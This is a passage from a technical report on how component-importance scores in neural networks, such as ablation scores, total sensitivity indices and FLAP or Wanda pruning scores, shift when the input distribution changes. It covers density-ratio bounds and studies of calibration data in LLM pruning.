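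Zero ablation doesn't require a reference corpus, but its scores still depend on the test prompts. It uses the same formula with c = 0, so a component's score rises as its mean moves away from zero. For f = 3x_1 + x_2, if the mean of x_2 on the test prompts rises from 0 to 4, the zero-ablation score of x_2 rises from 1 to 17, while that of x_1 stays at 9. The total indices stay at 0.90 for x_1 and 0.10 for x_2.

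### Which scores react

The table shows whether each change alters the order of x_1 and x_2. The ablation scores are mean squared changes in f, not divided by D. In every row except the last, mean ablation uses the average over the test prompts.

| Change | T_i | ν_i | C_i ν_i / D | Mean ablation | Zero ablation | Activation variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spreads change, f = 3x_1 + x_2 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
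| Means change places, f = x_1 x_2 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Mean of x_2 rises from 0 to 4, f = 3x_1 + x_2 | No | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| Mean of x_2 rises from 0 to 3, f = x_1 + 5 max(0, x_2 − 3) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| x_3 starts to vary, f = 3x_1 + x_2 + x_3 | No, but both fall | No | No, but both fall | No | No | No |
| Only the reference corpus changes, f = 3x_1 + x_2 | No | No | No | Yes | No | No |

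A stable ranking under one score is therefore only weak evidence that the ranking would be stable under another. In the first row, ν_i has the same values on both corpora, but the order of the total indices reverses. When only the means change, the ranking by zero ablation or by T_i can reverse without the other. For f = x_1 x_2, only the ranking by T_i reverses. The zero-ablation ranking reverses for f = 3x_1 + x_2, where T_i stays the same.

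Pruning methods that rank neurons by activation variance could miss reversals in importance caused by interactions or by thresholds in later layers, because these can change a neuron's importance without changing how much its activations vary. The methods are more likely to detect a reversal caused by a threshold in the neuron itself, because the neuron's output then varies more on inputs that activate it.

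## How far a change of inputs can move an index

The examples so far show the effect of a known change of corpus. Researchers usually know the deployment distribution Q only in part, so they need limits on how far an index can move that hold for any Q close enough to P. One measure of closeness is the density ratio r, how many times as likely an input is under Q as under P.

### A bound from the density ratio

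Suppose r lies between m and M for every input. Because r averages 1 over P, m is at most 1 and M is at least 1. The total part V_i is the smallest mean squared error possible when predicting f from all components except i, which Hart and Gremaud prove without assuming independence. The bound below follows from that fact by a short derivation made for this report, not taken from the literature.

1. Take the best prediction for P, whose error on P is V_i(P). Each input counts at most M times as much on Q, so the same prediction has an error of at most M V_i(P) there. The best prediction for Q does at least as well, so V_i(Q) ≤ M V_i(P).
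2. Take the best prediction for Q. Each input counts at least m times as much on Q as on P, so V_i(Q) is at least m times the error of this prediction on P. That error is at least V_i(P), so V_i(Q) ≥ m V_i(P).
3. The variance D is the smallest error of a prediction that uses no components at all, so it obeys the same limits. Dividing V_i by D gives

(m/M) T_i(P) ≤ T_i(Q) ≤ (M/m) T_i(P).

Two components keep their order if the larger V_i on P is more than M/m times the smaller, because the change of inputs multiplies the larger by at least m and the smaller by at most M.

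For example, suppose half the prompts in P are English and half are code. On English f equals x_1, which has variance 1, and on code f equals x_2, which has variance 5. Both variables have mean zero, and other components indicate the kind of prompt. Then V_1 = 0.5, V_2 = 2.5 and D = 3, so the total indices are 0.17 and 0.83. If Q is 90% English, r is 1.8 on English and 0.2 on code, so M/m is 9. V_1 rises to 0.9 and V_2 falls to 0.5, which reverses their order. The bound allows this because V_2 was five times V_1 under P, which is less than M/m. The change multiplies V_1 by exactly M and V_2 by exactly m, so no tighter limit on V_i can hold for every f.

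Resample ablation uses two prompts, so its limits are wider when both come from the corpus. A pair of prompts is then between m² and M² times as likely under Q as under P, and a component's lead has to exceed (M/m)². If each prompt keeps the same donor prompts under Q as under P, a lead greater than M/m is enough.

The bound can be useful when Q only changes how often each kind of prompt occurs. Suppose one relation makes up 5% of a set of factual prompts and Q raises its share to 10%. Then r is 2 for that relation and 0.95 for the others, so M/m is 2.1. In the factual-recall ranking by Guo and colleagues, the first MLP block had 4.1 times the swap index of the runner-up. Ignoring sampling noise, it would therefore stay first if each prompt kept its donors. If the donors also came from Q, the block would need 4.5 times the runner-up's index for the bound to guarantee first place.

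The upper limit is useful even when m is 0. In the study mentioned earlier, GPT-2 small solved 79.7% of the indirect-object prompts. If Q contains only those successes, m is 0 and M is 1/0.797, or about 1.25, so a component's V_i on the successes is at most about 1.25 times its V_i on the whole corpus.

### The same bound for the Poincaré constant

The gradient bound C_i ν_i / D also depends on the Poincaré constant, which changes with the distribution of component i. Let m_i and M_i be the limits on the density ratio of that component's activations alone. The bounded perturbation lemma, which Roustant and colleagues include in their survey of such results, then gives

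C_i(Q) ≤ (M_i/m_i) C_i(P).

The proof is similar. For any smooth function g of component i, the variance of g under Q is at most M_i times its variance under P. The Poincaré inequality limits the variance under P to C_i(P) times the mean squared slope of g under P. That mean squared slope is at most 1/m_i times the mean squared slope under Q.

This gives an upper limit on the constant for the earlier example with a gap, where one activation in a thousand fell between 1 and 2 and the rest lay evenly on either side. The ratio of that density to the density of an even spread from 0 to 3 is about 500 times higher outside the gap than inside it. The even spread has a constant of 0.91, so the constant with the gap is at most 456. The earlier calculation with a ramp function gave a lower limit of 249.

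The lemma is useful when a researcher can measure gradients on Q but knows the constant only for a similar distribution. If the researcher has gradients only from P, the first bound is better. It gives V_i(Q) ≤ M C_i(P) ν_i(P), provided the components are independent under P.

### Why the ratio is usually too large

Small differences multiply. Suppose an input has 100 independent coordinates, each uniform from 0 to 1 under P. Under Q, each coordinate's density rises in a straight line from 0.9 to 1.1. The ratio for a whole input is the product of 100 such numbers, so

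M/m = (1.1/0.9)^100 ≈ 5 × 10^8.

Yet P and Q are hard to tell apart. Each coordinate's mean moves by only 0.06 standard deviations, and the best possible classifier would correctly identify whether an input came from P or Q about 61% of the time. If f is a weighted sum of the coordinates, every V_i falls by 0.3% and the total indices don't change. The bound must also hold for functions that vary only on the rare inputs where nearly all the coordinates are high or nearly all are low.

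D'Amour, Ding and colleagues (2017), in *Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates*, show how much a bounded ratio demands. Their setting is causal inference, where treated and untreated people must be similar enough to compare. For d independent coordinates with variance 1, their result limits the average difference between the means under P and Q to

√((1 − m)(M − 1) / d).

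With m = 1/2 and M = 2, this limit is 0.07 standard deviations for 100 coordinates and 0.007 for 10,000. The limit is weaker if the coordinates are strongly correlated, as activations often are. D'Amour and colleagues point out that for a normally distributed variable, any difference between the two distributions makes the ratio unbounded in at least one direction. None of the normal examples in the previous section therefore satisfy the two-sided bound.

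For real text, a classifier can show how large M/m must be. D'Amour and colleagues prove that a bounded ratio limits the accuracy of every classifier. Conversely, if a classifier sees equal numbers of inputs from P and Q and is right a share a of the time, M/m is at least

(a / (1 − a))².

This is because M is at least the ratio on the inputs the classifier assigns to Q, and m is at most the ratio on the rest. The first ratio divided by the second is smallest when both kinds of error are equally common.

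Mansour and Heckel (2024), in *Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training*, trained a 160-million-parameter transformer to distinguish text from C4 and FineWeb, two datasets drawn from the same public web crawl with similar filtering. The classifier was right 88% of the time, compared with 63% for two machine learning researchers. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, asked 12 language models whether transcripts came from evaluations or real use, and reported the models' AUROC, the probability that a model gives a random evaluation transcript a higher "evaluation" score than a random deployment transcript. The same formula holds with AUROC in place of a.

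| Comparison | Accuracy or AUROC | M/m is at least |
|---|---|---|
| C4 and FineWeb, human readers | 0.63 | 3 |
| C4 and FineWeb without formatting, trained classifier | 0.72 | 7 |
| C4 and FineWeb, trained classifier | 0.88 | 54 |
| Evaluation and deployment, lowest-scoring models | 0.76 | 10 |
| Evaluation and deployment, highest-scoring model | 0.89 | 65 |

These values of M/m are minimums, and a better classifier could raise them. Two corpora that look alike to a researcher can still have a large ratio. Some of the difference is in formatting, which may not matter to f. Removing line breaks, lists and similar formatting lowered the accuracy from 87% to 72%. The evaluation figures also partly reflect the mix of transcripts, since the evaluation set was mostly short questions and the deployment set had more coding sessions. The ratio is larger between sources that differ more in kind. Mansour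 and Heckel separated six sources, including Wikipedia and GitHub, with 98.25% accuracy, which implies that M/m exceeds 3,000 for at least one pair.

The ratio at a given set of activations is an average over all the prompts that produce them, so it stays between m and M and may be closer to 1 than the ratio for individual prompts. But averaging does not remove the difference between evaluation and deployment. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that a linear classifier on a model's activations can separate evaluation prompts from real users' prompts, whatever the model's size or architecture.

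The bound is tighter if f depends on only a few coordinates. If the coordinates are independent and f uses three of the 100, only the ratio for those three matters, and M/m falls to 1.8. But to use this tighter bound, a researcher would already need to know which coordinates f depends on under both P and Q.

Another option is to measure the difference by an average instead of an extreme. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, K, is the mean of log r over Q. *MMSE Bounds Under Kullback-Leibler Divergence Constraints on the Joint Input-Output Distribution* (2020) limits the smallest mean squared error for all distributions within a given divergence of a normal one. The worst distribution for a given prediction favours inputs with large errors, and its density ratio grows exponentially with the squared error. Applied to V_i, the same reasoning gives V_i(Q) ≤ c V_i(P), where c is the solution above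 1 of

c − 1 − ln c = 2K,

provided the error in predicting f is normally distributed on P. In the example with 100 coordinates, K is 0.17 and c is about 2, so V_i can at most roughly double. This is far more informative than 5 × 10^8, but it depends on the assumption about large errors, which are rare in a sample of a few hundred prompts.

Neither approach copes with new kinds of input. If Q contains inputs that never occur under P, both M and K are infinite.

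### Adding new inputs to the old ones

Suppose deployment inputs are a mixture of the old distribution and a new one, R:

Q = (1 − ε)P + εR.

For instance, R could be code, with P consisting only of prose. Any prediction's error on Q is then (1 − ε) times its error on P plus ε times its error on R. Neither error can be below the minimum for that distribution, so

V_i(Q) ≥ (1 − ε)V_i(P) + εV_i(R).

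*Estimation in Gaussian Noise* (2010) proves the corresponding result for estimating a signal from a noisy measurement. Its proof uses the fact that learning which of the two distributions an input came from can't make the best estimate worse.

Influence found on P therefore persists in absolute terms. If a fifth of the inputs in the deployment distribution Q are new inputs from R, V_i keeps at least 80% of its value on P, whatever the new inputs are. A squared swap score keeps at least 64% if the donor prompts also come from Q, because both prompts come from P in 64% of pairs. Signed scores have no such guarantee, because the effects on P and R can cancel.

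The guarantee weakens as P's share of Q shrinks. If indirect-object prompts make up one in a thousand deployed prompts, a component found on them is guaranteed only to keep at least a thousandth of its V_i. If the exact templates never occur in deployment, there is no guarantee.

There is no corresponding guarantee for a component that appears unimportant. If V_i(P) is zero, V_i(Q) is at least εV_i(R), and nothing measured on P limits V_i(R). The Llama head that matters for code but hardly at all for Wikipedia is close to this case. A limit exists if f always stays within a range of width L, because replacing one prediction with another can then cause a squared error of at most L²:

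V_i(Q) ≤ (1 − ε)V_i(P) + εL².

If the logit difference lies between −10 and 10, L² is 400. Even a 1% share of new inputs could then raise V_i by as much as 4, which is a lot if f has a variance of 10 on P.

A component can matter on the mixture even if it matters on neither part. Let f = 4x_i, where x_i is always 0 on P and always 1 on R. V_i is zero on each, but on an equal mixture it is 4 if no other component reveals which distribution the prompt came from. In a real network, other components probably would reveal this and bring V_i back towards zero, but swapping x_i between a prompt from P and one from R would still change f. Borgonovo, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Global Sensitivity Analysis with Mixtures*, point out that inputs can be dependent in a mixture even if they are independent under each distribution. The lower bound on V_i still holds without independence, but the gradient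 bound may not.

T_i can still fall when V_i doesn't because, as in the previous section, D can grow. In a mixture, D also includes the difference between the two means:

D(Q) = (1 − ε)D(P) + εD(R) + ε(1 − ε)(difference in mean f)².

Suppose f = 3x_1 + x_2, where x_1 and x_2 each have variance 1, and a third component adds 30 to f on the 10% of inputs that are new. The new inputs leave V_1 at 9 but raise the total variance D from 10 to 91, so T_1 falls from 0.90 to 0.10.

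### Reweighting existing runs

A researcher can estimate an index under a specific Q without running the network again. They weight each run from P by its density ratio and use weighted averages instead of plain ones in the formulas for V_i and D. If the donors also come from Q, the weight for a swap is the product of the two prompts' density ratios.

Large differences in weight make the estimate less precise. A weighted average over n prompts is roughly as precise as a plain average over n / E[r²] prompts, where the expectation is over P. For the 100 slightly tilted coordinates, a weighted average over 500 prompts is about as precise as a plain average over 358. Reweighting works well in this example because extreme ratios are very rare, even though the worst-case bound is useless.

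Reweighting the prompts to match a new input distribution fails for the rarely active component in the previous section. When the mean of x_2 rises by one standard deviation, 500 reweighted prompts give as much information as 184 prompts drawn from the new distribution. For a rise of two standard deviations they are equivalent to 9 prompts, and for three, to less than one. Given how well a classifier can separate C4 from FineWeb, 500 reweighted passages from one are equivalent to at most 120 from the other, and possibly far fewer.

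### Searching for the worst nearby distribution

Often there is no specific Q to test. Hart and Gremaud therefore search near P for the distribution that changes the indices most. Their method uses only the runs that produced the original indices:

1. They estimate the total indices in the usual way and keep all the inputs and values of f.
2. They calculate the derivative of T_i with respect to the density, which is how T_i responds to a little extra probability in any region. Since T_i = V_i / D, this response is the change in V_i minus T_i times the change in D, all divided by D.
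3. They divide the input space into boxes with a regression tree, an algorithm that repeatedly splits the range of one input where this most improves a prediction of f. The boxes are therefore smaller where f varies more. Each contains at least 50 samples.
4. They raise the density in boxes where the response is positive and lower it where the response is negative. The step in each box equals the lowest density found there, so the result can't become negative.
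5. They multiply the whole perturbation by a number δ between −1 and 1, reweight the existing runs and recompute every index. They try about 60 values of δ and keep those for which the relative sampling error of each index grows by a factor of at most 1.5.

They repeat this for each index, both as it stands and divided by the sum of all the total indices.

The English and code example shows why the last step recomputes the indices instead of extrapolating from the derivative. With one box for each language, extra English prompts raise T_1 and extra code prompts lower it. At δ = 0.8, the share of English prompts rises from 50% to 90%. Linear extrapolation gives a T_1 of 0.39, but the actual value is 0.64.

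Hart and Gremaud first tested the method on the g-function, a standard test function that multiplies ten factors, each depending on one uniformly distributed input. The first input has a total index of about 0.67. They repeated the estimate 32 times at each of four sample sizes, from 1,000 to 50,000. The perturbed indices varied about as much between repetitions as the original ones, so reweighting added little noise. The perturbations had a slightly larger effect with more samples, because the tree could make smaller boxes.

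The largest δ that passed the error test was 0.33. For a uniform distribution, this makes the density in some boxes about twice as high as in others (1.33/0.67). By the density-ratio bound, no total index could then more than double or fall by more than half. C4 and FineWeb differ by a factor of at least 54. An index that changes little in this search is therefore stable under mild reweighting, which is a much smaller change than switching between those two corpora.

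### How the method misled in the Lorenz example

The final test uses the Lorenz system, three equations that describe convection in the atmosphere. Its six uncertain inputs are three physical parameters and three starting values. The output f is the ratio of two of the system's variables after one unit of time. Hart and Gremaud use 10,000 samples.

In the first case, all six inputs are uniformly distributed. Two of the physical parameters have the largest indices, but the perturbations change the size of these indices and the parameters' relative importance. The third starting value has little influence under any perturbation, so it is reasonable to ignore it.

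In the second case, only the distribution of that third starting value changes. It now favours low values, and its density is close to zero at the top of the range. The method classes all the indices as robust, including the two it had just classed as uncertain.

This happened because the tree never split on the third starting value, which hardly helps to predict f. Every box therefore covered that value's whole range, including the part where the density is close to zero. The step in a box can't exceed the lowest density in that box, so the method tested only tiny perturbations and found only tiny changes.

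Hart and Gremaud fixed this by building larger boxes from the other five inputs and splitting each box into four along the range of the third starting value. The indices then moved more, though still less than in the first case. A finding of robustness is therefore hard to interpret unless we know how far the method moved the distribution.

Hart and Gremaud's later method, described in the previous section, doesn't need boxes in the full input space. On a weighted sum of ten inputs, they found larger changes with this method than with their first, especially when the inputs had bell-shaped distributions, where they found hardly any change with the first. The later method suits independent inputs, while the first can also introduce dependence between inputs, which tends to lower the total indices.

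### What prompts would require

The first method is poorly suited to activations. Hart and Gremaud list distributions far from uniform as one of its main limitations, and many neurons have such distributions because they are rarely active. The method also draws new values of a component given all the others. If the other activations identify the prompt, they determine the component's value, so there is no different value to draw.

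A version for language models could instead change the weights of groups of prompts, defined by features such as language, length, topic or template. The score would be the squared effect of a swap with an ordinary donor. If each prompt keeps its donors, the response of the index to extra weight on a prompt is

[½(f − f_swap)² − T_i (f − mean f)²] / D,

where T_i stands for the swap index on P. All these quantities are available from the original runs. Multiplying the weights in a group by a common factor would also avoid the problem in the second Lorenz case, because a few rare prompts would no longer limit the change for the whole group.

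A tree that predicts f could put English and code in the same group if f has the same average on both, even if a head matters only on code. A tree that predicts the squared swap effect would separate them, but each component would need its own tree. With at least 50 prompts in each group, a corpus of 500 allows at most ten groups.

Reweighting can't add prompts that are missing from the sample. When the input ranges are uncertain, Hart and Gremaud suggest starting with a wide distribution that puts most of its probability near the expected values. For prompts, this means including some code, other languages and unusual formats from the start, and giving them low weights when estimating the indices for P. A researcher can then raise those weights to see which components become important, without running the network again.

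## Measured rank changes in pruning

Pruning tests importance rankings on a large scale. Engineers often delete 20% to 60% of a model, choosing the parts that score lowest on a small calibration set, which serves as the probe corpus. The pruned model then has to work on other inputs. If the ranking depends heavily on the calibration text, engineers may delete parts the model needs to handle those inputs.

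Most pruning studies report how well the pruned model performs, and few compare importance rankings directly. A large change in rank can have almost no effect on performance, and performance can change for reasons unrelated to rank. Structured pruning removes whole components, such as neurons or heads, while unstructured pruning removes individual weights and so gives only indirect evidence about how components rank.

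### The FLAP score

FLAP, short for fluctuation-based adaptive structured pruning, ranks neurons and attention heads by how much their activations vary. Let x_j be the activation of neuron j in an MLP block, σ_j² its variance over the calibration set, and w_j the vector of weights that carries it into the block's output. *Everybody Prune Now* (2024) gives the score as

σ_j² ‖w_j‖²,

where ‖w_j‖² is the sum of the squared weights. For an attention head, the formula uses the head's activations and output weights.

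The block's output, y = Σ w_j x_j, is linear in the activations. Replacing x_j with an independent draw x_j′ changes the output by w_j(x_j′ − x_j), which has mean squared length 2σ_j²‖w_j‖². By the resampling formula, V_j is half of that, or σ_j²‖w_j‖². For independent neurons, the FLAP score is therefore exactly V_j, computed for the block's output instead of f.

Suppose the model's output f is a linear function of the block's output, f = g · y. Then V_j is σ_j²(g · w_j)², which is at most ‖g‖² times the FLAP score. In this case, a low FLAP score guarantees a small V_j, but a neuron with a high score may write in a direction that later layers don't use, which would make its V_j small too.

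A neuron's FLAP score is the exact error from replacing that neuron with its mean, which is what FLAP does when it deletes a neuron and adds a constant to compensate. This is true even when neurons vary together, but in that case their scores don't add up to the error from deleting them all.

Wanda, another common method, multiplies the size of a weight by the size of the activation it acts on. The squared score is proportional to w²(σ² + m²), where m and σ² are the activation's mean and variance, so it measures the error from setting the weight to zero. Wanda therefore differs from FLAP in the same way that zero ablation differs from mean ablation.

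### How far the ranks move

Liu and colleagues, mentioned earlier, provide the clearest measurement of rank changes. The median rank correlation was 0.98 for a new sample of the same corpus and 0.62 for a switch between WikiText2 and PTB. The measurement covers all the MLP layers of a model. The caption doesn't name the model or the score, but their main tests use LLaMA2-7B, and they use FLAP as the example when they define a change in rank.

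These correlations are easier to interpret as changes in rank. If they are Spearman correlations, the usual kind, a correlation of ρ means that the root-mean-square change in rank is about √((1 − ρ)/6) of the whole ranking. In LLaMA2-7B, where each MLP block has 11,008 neurons, a new sample gives a change of 6%, or about 640 places, and a new corpus gives a change of 25%, or about 2,800 places.

Pruning depends only on which side of the cut-off each neuron falls. If the two sets of scores follow a joint normal distribution after rescaling, a correlation of 0.98 means that the top halves of the two rankings share about 94% of their neurons. At a correlation of 0.62, they share about 72%, compared with 50% for unrelated rankings, so switching corpora would replace more than a quarter of the neurons that survive.

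The FLAP score can change between corpora only through the activation variance σ_j², because the weights stay the same. If FLAP produced these figures, they show that activation variance differs between news and encyclopaedia text, and the true change in importance could be larger or smaller than the measured change.

### What a change in rank costs

The overlap between two sets of surviving neurons is a poor guide to how much their errors differ. Suppose a layer has four independent neurons with scores of 10, 5.1, 5 and 1 on the deployment inputs, and we have to delete two. Deleting the last two is best and gives an error of 6. A calibration set that swaps the scores of the middle two neurons raises the error to 6.1, while one that swaps the scores of the first and last raises it to 15, even though one of the two surviving neurons is wrong in both cases.

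Liu and colleagues pruned LLaMA2-7B with FLAP on each corpus, keeping half of the model, so the performance figures can be compared with the rank correlation. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. Accuracy is the average over seven common-sense reasoning tests, where random guessing would score about 36%.

| Calibration text | Perplexity on WikiText2 | Perplexity on PTB | Accuracy (%) |
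|---|---|---|---|
| None (intact model) | 12.2 | 48.4 | 62.9 |
| WikiText2 | 42.8 | 152.5 | 41.5 |
| PTB | 63.9 | 119.6 | 40.6 |
| Both, pooled | 46.6 | 120.7 | 40.7 |

Calibrating on a corpus helps preserve the model's ability to predict that kind of text. Calibrating on PTB instead of WikiText2 raises the perplexity on WikiText2 by 49% and lowers it on PTB by 22%. Accuracy differs by only one point, but both pruned models are already close to guessing, so this is weak evidence that the change in ranks is harmless. We can't attribute the whole difference in perplexity to the ranking, because FLAP also uses the calibration text to compute the constants that replace the deleted neurons.

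Which calibration text works better can depend on whether the pruned model is judged by perplexity or by task accuracy. In *DIVE into MoE* (2025), pruning with FLAP gave a perplexity up to 9.90 higher when calibrated on C4 than on a mixture of 24 datasets, but average accuracy on other tasks was 1.39% higher with C4.

### Correcting for drift

Liu and colleagues' own method, GPrune-LLM, corrects the ranking by using each neuron's drift, meaning its change in rank between two corpora. It has three steps:

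1. It groups the neurons in each layer so that members of a group have similar weights and similar drift, and ranks neurons only against others in their group.
2. It looks for groups with high drift and no especially high scores. For each of these, it takes the scores from whichever corpus ranks the group more consistently across random subsets.
3. It learns a separate cut-off for each group by training on both corpora.

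At 50% retention on LLaMA2-7B, GPrune-LLM's correction raises FLAP's accuracy from 41.5% to 46.4%, and that of a structured version of Wanda from 39.4% to 45.0%. The selection of neurons changes most where the ranks are unstable. The overlap between the neurons kept by FLAP and by GPrune-LLM (the number kept by both, divided by the number kept by either) is 0.71 in the fifth of groups with the least drift and 0.31 in the fifth with the most. Choosing neurons at random at the same rates would give about 0.24, so the correction discards most of FLAP's ranking of the groups with the most drift.

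However, most of the gain doesn't depend on drift. Learning cut-offs for arbitrary groups of equal size raises FLAP's accuracy to 44.9%, which accounts for 3.4 of the 4.9 points gained. Grouping the neurons by drift and weights adds 0.3 points, and changing the source of the scores adds 1.2. Most of these results come from single runs. When Liu and colleagues repeated the pruning with three random seeds, using a variant of FLAP that gives more weight to some tokens, the standard deviation was 0.64 points. The 0.3-point gain could easily be noise, and the 1.2-point gain is less than twice the standard deviation.

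The correction also requires more than a second corpus. Pooling WikiText2 and PTB lowers FLAP's accuracy slightly, as the table shows, and lowers the token-weighted variant's from 45.7% to 42.0%. For structured Wanda, averaging the ranks from the two corpora raises accuracy from 39.4% to 42.0%.

### Averages that hide opposite effects

Several studies have found that calibration text makes little difference to average accuracy. *Self-calibration for Language Model Quantization and Pruning* (2024) reports an average accuracy of 54.3% for the small model Phi-2 when calibrated on 128 examples from C4, and 54.5% with 16 examples generated by the model itself. *Ghosted Layers* (2026) removes 7 or 11 whole layers and fits a replacement for them. Across three models, switching its calibration text from C4 to WikiText-2 changed average accuracy over nine tests by at most 1.09 points.

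Williams and Aletras (2023) found in *On the Impact of Calibration Data in Post-training Quantization and Pruning* that performance on downstream tasks varied substantially with the calibration data, whereas earlier work had suggested more robustness. Later researchers nevertheless cite the study for its modest differences in average accuracy. Both descriptions can be right, since gains on some tasks can cancel losses on others.

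In *Rethinking Calibration for High-Sparsity LLM Pruning*, Xu, Xing and colleagues (2026) compared 15 sources of calibration text. They removed individual weights from LLaMA-3.1-8B and measured how much of the intact model's score the pruned model retained on four kinds of task. The "general" tasks cover word prediction and trivia. The Balanced calibration set draws equally on general, common-sense, code and mathematics text, and MetaMath is a set of mathematics problems with solutions. The table shows the percentage retained after they removed 60% of the weights.

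| Method | Calibration text | General | Common sense | Code | Mathematics | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wanda | C4 | 41.7 | 80.6 | 1.3 | 12.4 | 34.0 |
| Wanda | MetaMath | 35.3 | 80.0 | 6.7 | 17.9 | 34.9 |
| Wanda | Balanced | 40.9 | 79.8 | 14.7 | 15.8 | 37.8 |
| SparseGPT | C4 | 60.7 | 84.4 | 0.4 | 14.5 | 40.0 |
| SparseGPT | MetaMath | 46.2 | 81.8 | 19.9 | 52.2 | 50.0 |
| SparseGPT | Balanced | 59.7 | 85.3 | 52.3 | 37.8 | 58.8 |

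Under Wanda, C4 and MetaMath give almost the same mean score, but C4 retains 6.4 points more general ability and 5.5 points less mathematics. Common-sense scores hardly change from row to row. Someone who tested only common sense would conclude that the choice of calibration text doesn't matter, but under SparseGPT, whether the model can still write code depends on that choice.

Some of the calibration text comes from the training portions of the same mathematics and code benchmarks that supply the test questions. But C4, MetaMath and Balanced ranked in the same order under SparseGPT on a second set of benchmarks that shared no tasks with the calibration text.

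The effect is smaller when pruning is less severe. When Wanda removed 40% of the weights, the mean varied by only 2.7 points across seven sources, although retention of mathematics still ranged from 63.6% to 72.6%. Pruning with balanced text preserved slightly less code ability than pruning with C4 (74.6% against 76.8%), even though a quarter of the balanced text came from the code pool. Including text of a given kind therefore doesn't guarantee that the matching ability survives.

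Xu and colleagues also looked for properties of the text that predict the results. Of 48 correlations, one remained significant after correction for multiple tests: models pruned with Wanda retained less general ability when the source text had more repeated four-word sequences (ρ = −0.79).

### Selection and repair

Of the two methods in the table, Wanda uses calibration text only to choose which weights to delete and leaves the others unchanged. SparseGPT also uses the text when adjusting the remaining weights to compensate for the deletions. Mean retention varied by 4.4 points between calibration sets under Wanda and by 18.8 points under SparseGPT.

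Wanda's 4.4-point range comes from selecting different weights, because the text affects nothing else in the method. The larger range under SparseGPT may come mostly from its adjustments to the remaining weights. Xu and colleagues say the results are consistent with this explanation but don't establish it. SparseGPT also selects weights by a different score, which may contribute to the difference. On Qwen2.5-7B, replacing C4 with Balanced raised the mean by 13.9 points under Wanda and 23.9 under SparseGPT. Selection alone can therefore have a large effect, and its size depends on the model.

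Xiang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Think Before You Prune*, used SparseGPT to remove half the weights of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a reasoning model that writes out a long chain of thought before it answers. With web or encyclopaedia text as calibration data, the model lost 3.3 points on grade-school mathematics but more than 10 on each of the harder tests. Calibrating on mathematics problems with worked solutions instead recovered 7 to 8 points on three harder mathematics tests.

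On GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 science questions, the mathematics data led to a score 2.2 points lower than ordinary text did. This difference is small for so few questions, and both scores were close to the 25% expected from guessing. Solutions that the model had written itself had a clearer effect, raising the score to 35.1%, which was 10.7 points above the mathematics data. The advantage disappeared when Xiang and colleagues removed the chain of thought from these solutions.

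One likely reason is that most of the text a reasoning model processes in use is its own output. A question may take up a hundred tokens and the chain of thought several thousand, so self-generated text is closer to the deployment distribution than any textbook solution. Scores were also higher when the calibration questions were ones the intact model answered correctly at most half the time, rather than ones it always answered correctly, by 6.3 points on the AIME mathematics competition and 8.6 on GPQA. These experiments measure only performance, and under SparseGPT they can't separate the effect of better choices about which weights to remove from the effect of better adjustments to the remaining weights.

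### Experts across domains and languages

Experts are much larger than weights or neurons, and there are fewer of them to choose from when pruning. In *Towards Robust Calibration Dataset for Domain-General Mixture of Experts Pruning*, Salim, Wu and colleagues (2026) pruned gpt-oss-20b, which has 32 experts in each layer. For each layer, their method looks for the set of experts that best reproduces the layer's original output on the calibration text. Scoring whole sets avoids the problem with adding up individual scores. But there are more than 10 million ways to keep 24 experts out of 32, so the method has to search without trying them all.

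The choice of calibration text made fairly little difference to moderate pruning. Adding more text beyond a small number of sequences didn't consistently improve results. Calibration in English also worked well for tests in seven languages, including Arabic, Japanese and Chinese, as long as most experts remained. With fewer experts left, performance fell faster when the calibration and test languages differed.

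Salim and colleagues also compared calibration on competition mathematics, on C4 and on a private Chinese corpus covering many subjects:

| Calibration text | MathQA (%) | MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (intact model) | 36.5 | 56.3 |
| Competition mathematics | 40.8 | 58.5 |
| C4 | 38.9 | 61.7 |
| Private Chinese corpus | 40.5 | 61.1 |

The mathematics text gave the best result on MathQA, a mathematics test, and C4 gave the best on MMLU, which covers many subjects. This is the same pattern as in the study by Xu and colleagues, but much weaker. All three pruned models scored higher than the intact one, so these tests may not detect what the pruning removed.

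Stable performance doesn't imply that pruning kept the same experts, because different languages could select different experts that do the job equally well. Salim and colleagues leave the analysis of language-specific routing to future work. An engineer might not mind if the experts differ, but if so, a researcher who wants to know which experts handle a task would get a different answer from each corpus.

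### Text quality and sampling noise

In *NIRVANA*, Ai, Wei and colleagues (2025) found no consistent relationship between a pruned model's performance and the quality, diversity or quantity of its calibration text. They scored each neuron or head by multiplying each of its weights by the gradient of the model's output with respect to that weight, then adding up the absolute values of the products. They computed these scores on text from BookCorpus, a collection of books.

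As calibration text, a list of invented names and titles from a fantasy story gave a perplexity of 105 on WikiText. A grammatical passage about the Crusades gave 223, and a rambling, absurd passage gave 534. These results are evidence against judging calibration text by how well it reads, but the choice of text still matters, since it changed the perplexity by a factor of five.

If the samples all came from BookCorpus, this variation is sampling noise rather than the effect of a new corpus. Such noise would be unsurprising, because Ai and colleagues normally calibrate on only 32 passages of 128 tokens, or 4,096 tokens in total. Liu and colleagues use 2,048 passages of the same length, 64 times as many, so their sampling errors should be about eight times smaller. The rank correlation of 0.98 between samples may therefore not apply to much smaller calibration sets, or to scores based on gradients.

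*PALS* (2026) argues that its scores should be stable because they rest on about 262,000 tokens per layer, and cites a report that Wanda's results are stable across calibration subsets. Neither point concerns a change of corpus. The token count also overstates the amount of independent information, because the tokens come from only 128 sequences and activations within a sequence are related.

To deal with the noise, Ai and colleagues pruned the model once with each of many samples, then kept the sample whose pruned model had output probabilities closest to the intact model's on separate text. With half of Llama3.1-8B removed, this lowered the perplexity on WikiText from 72 to 49. They repeated the selection with three different sets of separate text, and the same four samples ranked highest each time.

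## Measured changes in circuits, and whether they reflect different mechanisms

A pruned model's performance doesn't show which mechanism the model uses. If two sets of inputs produce different circuits, the network may use a different mechanism for each set, or each circuit may capture only part of the same mechanism.

### The BERT illusion

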